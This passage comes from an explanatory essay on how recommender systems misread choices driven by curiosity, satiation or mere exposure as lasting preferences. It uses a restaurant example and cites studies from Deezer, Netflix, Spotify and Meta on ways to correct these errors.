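This calculation assumes that the meals at B were as good as the diners expected. A diner with no bonus might overestimate B at 0.725 and then have meals that average 0.61. Her estimate would drop to about 0.625 after eight visits, so her probability of choosing B would also fall from 56% to 32%. After one visit it would be 42% instead of 45%, a difference that an analyst would need thousands of choices to detect. This kind of disappointment is common even without curiosity, because people who pick whatever looks best tend to pick things they have overestimated.

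Ratings would show that B's meals averaged about 0.6 for both diners. That is enough to correct the learner's ranking, which is what matters for most recommendations. But the ratings wouldn't show why either diner went to B. To find out, the app would have to ask diners before the meal how good they expected it to be.

When people don't leave ratings, their next choice can serve as one. Chan and colleagues consider someone who stays with an option after a good outcome and switches at random after a bad one. On her own, a diner like this never settles on the best restaurant, because even an excellent one sometimes serves a bad meal. But if meals are simply good or bad, each choice shows how the last meal went, so a program that helps her can do as well as if it saw every outcome. A more skilful diner, who allows for an occasional bad meal, may be harder to help because a single repeat visit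 is weaker evidence of how her last meal went.

We could also estimate b by comparing customers who have different amounts of experience with similar restaurants, as suggested earlier for food deliveries. A customer whose uncertainty about B is 0.15 would have a bonus of 0.075, half the newcomer's 0.15. But she probably went to those similar restaurants because she likes that kind of food, so a fairer test would give free meals there to people picked at random.

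People learn less about their tastes from products that always come in the same combination. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her tastes from what a provider offers her, often in bundles. If a delivery app always sells the same curry with the same bread, she may not learn which of them she enjoys, and her orders can't reveal a preference she hasn't formed. The provider in the model may want to promote or hinder this learning, depending on which is more profitable.

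People may also explore to learn about what they already have. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) proposes that this can be the main purpose of looking at alternatives. A tenant might view three flats to check whether her rent is fair, and a property website would infer that she wants to move. Likewise, a diner who tries B once and goes back to A may have had a good meal and learned that A is as good as she thought.

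### When repeats mislead

Repeats are better evidence than first choices, but satiation can affect choices in the same way as learning. Suppose a diner has no bonus and rightly expects B to be better by 0.025, but after eight visits she has tired of it and enjoys it 0.10 less. Her probability of choosing B falls from 56% to 32%, as it would if a bonus had worn off. A program that applied the two equations above would estimate her b as 0.5 and wrongly infer that she had never expected to like B much.

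A break from B would help distinguish the tired diner from the curious one. After a few months, the tired diner's appetite should recover and her probability should return to 56%, while a curious diner who believes the restaurant hasn't changed should stay at 32%.

Satiation can cause the first visit too. If a diner is tired of A and temporarily enjoys it 0.125 less, she'll choose B 56% of the time even with b = 0. A value learner that treats the visit as evidence of a lasting preference makes the same error as before, although the diner wasn't exploring.

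If preferences follow choices, as Love argues, repeats can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose each visit raises B's appeal by 0.0125, whatever the food is like. After eight visits, the 0.10 increase offsets the smaller bonus, and the diner is back to choosing B 56% of the time. The program would reasonably treat B as a favourite, and B may be one by then. But if the app had offered restaurant C first, she might have become just as attached to it. Her repeats are therefore weak evidence of which restaurant would have suited her best.

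A recommender can produce such attachments on a large scale. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) finds in simulations that engagement can rise through mere exposure. The rise would then look like proof that the recommender had found what people wanted, even though it had partly created those wants.

### Treating new and repeat choices differently

A fairly direct remedy is to use separate models for familiar and unfamiliar options. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this for food delivery in *Recommender for Its Purpose*. Among regular customers in their data, 57% of orders in Stockholm, 42% in Singapore and 38% in Beijing were from restaurants the customer had used before. Their model for repeat orders favours restaurants the customer has used at similar times and for deliveries to similar places. Their model for orders from unfamiliar restaurants relies more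 on what other customers chose in the same situation.

New restaurants were much harder to recommend than ones the customer had used before. A customer may have ten past restaurants to choose from, but the Singapore data contain 7,296 in all. If a company judges a single model by its overall accuracy, the model can score well by predicting repeats, and the company may hardly notice that its suggestions of new restaurants are poor.

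Separate models also avoid comparing A with B directly, where the original error arose. But the error can remain within the list of new restaurants. If b is 0.5 and a diner's uncertainty is 0.15 for another ramen bar and 0.30 for her first Ethiopian restaurant, a model trained on first orders will overrate the Ethiopian restaurant by 0.075 relative to the ramen bar. Showing one combined list in the app also requires comparing A with B again. Li and colleagues combine the lists based on whether the customer seems likely to want something new. That may predict her order well without showing whether she will like the food.

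Sguerra and colleagues at Deezer tried a more gradual approach, in which some plays of a song count for more than others, whereas many recommenders treat ten plays as ten times the evidence of one. The researchers estimated how likely listeners are to play a song for at least 30 seconds, given how often they have already played it and how long ago. They treat a ninth play about a day after the eighth as a reliable sign of interest, and a fortieth play after a very long gap as a less reliable one.

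One version of the method weights each play by the estimated probability that a play in that situation reaches 30 seconds. A first play has no previous play to measure the gap from, so it gets a default weight of 0.5. If later plays had a weight of 0.75 each, ten plays of a song would total 7.25, or 14.5 times the weight of a single play. This reduces the influence of songs that people try once, which would make a value learner more accurate if many first plays come from curiosity.

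The improvement was small. The researchers set aside two songs for each listener and checked how often the recommender put them in its top ten. On Deezer, 2.47% of these songs made the top ten, up from 2.39% with simple counting. That is between one and two more songs for every thousand listeners. The version that did best on Deezer did worse than an existing method on data from Last.fm, where a different version did best.

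A likely reason for the modest result is that these weights describe how consistently people in general behave, not how sure a particular listener is that she likes the song. Every first play gets the same default weight, whether she has followed the band for years or has never heard of it. Someone who loves a song and has played it forty times may get a low weight because few other people play a song that often.

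### Correcting for what people saw

Netflix has worked on a different source of error, the recommender's effect on what people choose. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) first record the system's probability of selecting each item, which lets them give more weight to people who were unlikely to see it.

Suppose Netflix shows a comedy to 90 of 100 comedy fans and 10 of 100 other people. Half of the fans who see it press play, and so does a tenth of the others who see it. The raw figure of 46 plays from 100 showings overstates the comedy's appeal across the whole group, because most of the showings went to fans. Dividing each group's plays by the share of the group that was shown the comedy corrects for this. The fans' 45 plays divided by 0.9 and the others' single play divided by 0.1 add up to 60 plays among 200 people, or 30%.

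Guo and colleagues use such weights to estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if an item disappeared and the system's next-best choice replaced it. For a row of titles on the home page, they multiply how much engagement the row adds when it is available to a user by how often it is available. A niche row that adds ten minutes of viewing for 5% of users adds 0.5 minutes per user overall, while a broad row that adds one minute for 80% of users adds 0.8 minutes.

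The method works well for its intended purpose. Its estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the effects Netflix measured in 11 randomised tests, in which it actually removed rows. But the method corrects for who saw an item, not for why they chose it. If an app showed A and B in random positions to random diners, 56% would still pick B the first time. Removing the effect of curiosity from the estimate would require a different outcome, such as whether people come back. The formulas allow for such outcomes, but the 11 tests measured engagement.

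### Waiting for people to come back

In the restaurant example, a program that used only the orders made after eight visits to B would cut its error from 0.125 to 0.025. Long platform tests rely on the same idea when they count returning users instead of clicks. Waiting for these later outcomes takes time, so companies try to predict them from early behaviour. Salvador (2026) reports in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that Spotify has tested systems that estimate whether someone who discovers a podcast will keep listening over two months.

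A system that learns from past listeners could handle curiosity quite well. If they often finished the first episode of true-crime shows and then dropped them, the system would learn to discount such first plays without identifying the motive. But it would adjust for the average listener, so its estimates might still be wrong for someone unusually curious or cautious.

Whether people return is also a poor measure of preference for things they want only once. A reader may love a novel and never open it again, and someone who watches a good video on fixing a tap shouldn't need another. People may also return out of habit, or because a recommender keeps offering the same show. Customers on their eighth visit to a restaurant aren't typical, because most of those who had a bad first meal have stopped coming. A program that learned only from the remaining customers would overestimate how much newcomers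 would like the restaurant.

### Asking people directly

*Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Meta wanted users to tell it what they would rather see. The new controls let people describe their interests in their own words, and large language models interpret these descriptions (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Recommendations can change within the same session.

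A stated wish can correct errors that more clicking will not. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and she loses interest, but her feed may keep showing her material about the illness. She needed the information only until the results came, and she could explain that in one sentence.

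But Meta combines such instructions with its existing signals, so later behaviour may outweigh them. If a request to stop showing a topic counted as much as twenty clicks, a few weeks of absent-minded clicking could cancel it. Trattner argues that when someone pauses or removes a topic, the change should last for the stated period unless she deliberately reverses it. The effect of a softer request to see less of something could still change with her behaviour.

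Asking works less well for things people have never tried. A diner can say that she is tired of ramen, but she can't reliably say how much she would enjoy Ethiopian food. Asking how much she expects to like it and how sure she is would be more informative, since those answers correspond to m and s. Few people would answer these questions before every meal, but an app could ask a small random sample of customers and use the answers to estimate how much of a typical first order comes from curiosity.

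### Accurate predictions and bored listeners

A first try can also understate how much someone will come to like something. Many people need to hear an unfamiliar style of music several times before they enjoy it. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model of what happens when a recommender overlooks this, which his paper *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (2026) presents in full. In the model, enjoyment of a style rises with moderate exposure and falls with too much, and a recommender chooses music to maximise engagement.

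Suppose a listener has heard so much pop that her enjoyment of it has fallen to 0.50. Her enjoyment of jazz is 0.30 today but would reach 0.80 after two months of regular listening. If the service tests jazz for a month and finds that her enjoyment has reached only 0.45, it goes back to pop. It correctly predicts that she will enjoy pop at 0.50, but she never hears enough jazz to like it, and never has a long enough rest from pop to enjoy it properly again.

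Knight finds two ways for this to happen. A recommender may model familiarity correctly but evaluate its results over too short a period. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and ignore the effect of its own past recommendations. In that case it can reach what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, where wrong beliefs lead to actions whose results seem to support them. The service never stops recommending pop for long, so it never collects evidence that a break would help.

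*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a recommender with the wrong assumptions eventually stops exploring. It may also alternate between a good item that people are sick of and a mediocre one, playing each just enough to confirm its low estimate of both. Knight checked the mathematical results with a thousand simulated runs.

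His most surprising result is that moderate prediction error can make listeners better off. In the example, pop leads jazz by 0.20 at the start. If random errors in that comparison have a standard deviation of 0.05, jazz almost never comes out ahead. If the standard deviation is 0.20, jazz comes out ahead about 16% of the time, which may be often enough for the listener to develop a taste for it. With much larger errors, the service would choose nearly at random, and she would hear a lot of music she'd never like.

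The errors are useful only because the recommender explores too little. Salvador notes that a service could add variety on purpose, which should work better than relying on errors because the service can choose unfamiliar music that people have a good chance of coming to like. Salvador also stresses that the model contains no data on real subscribers and doesn't show that Spotify or Netflix has made its service stale.

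One large experiment gives some reason to doubt that more accurate recommendations always narrow what people consume. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025 and found that better recommendations raised engagement and moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. This doesn't contradict Knight, whose model concerns tastes that develop over years. A moderately popular crime drama may also feel just as familiar as a famous one.

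### What a first try does reveal

A defender of revealed preference could reply that the learner in the restaurant example made no mistake. The diners chose B slightly more often than A, so they wanted B that evening, partly for the information they would gain. A service that subtracted the bonus and ranked restaurants by m alone would always put A first, denying people something they value.

This is a strong argument. Suppose a diner tries B once and afterwards goes to whichever restaurant then looks better. She expects to lose 0.10 on the first meal. But B may be excellent, and if it isn't she can go back to A, so she expects to gain about 0.044 on each later meal. The trial is worthwhile if she has at least three more meals to come. Her bonus of 0.15 is what the trial would be worth to someone with three or four meals ahead of her, so it is not too large for a person who lives in the city.

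Ignoring the value of trying would also harm the service, because it would collect no evidence about B and so could never learn that some customers would love the place. Many people may already try too little, as the London commuters seem to have done, and a recommender that offered only proven favourites would make that worse.

The reply is right about what the diner wanted that evening, but it doesn't justify treating B as a lasting favourite. She went partly to find out what it was like, and that reason weakens once she has been. A value learner therefore needs to store how much she is likely to enjoy B separately from how much she currently wants to try it. It could also estimate how keen she is on trying new things in general, which may be a fairly stable part of her taste and would help it choose her next unfamiliar restaurant.

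A value learner should distinguish curiosity from a love of novelty where possible. A pub regular who always orders the guest beer has a lasting preference for having a new beer each week. A program that noted her order and offered her the same beer again would mistake her love of novelty for a preference for that beer.

Some services already try to judge when people want something unfamiliar. Salvador describes a Spotify system called GLIDE, which recommends podcasts based on a listener's established preferences and current context. In Spotify's tests on millions of users, it increased the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. That figure doesn't measure whether listeners liked the shows they discovered, but their later listening would help to show this.

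If the diner's first meal at B is the average one she expected, B's value to her falls from 0.75 to 0.71, which puts it below A. A service that responds to the visit by moving B up her list therefore moves it in the wrong direction. It should wait to see whether she rates the meal highly or goes back, and in the meantime it could suggest another restaurant she hasn't tried.
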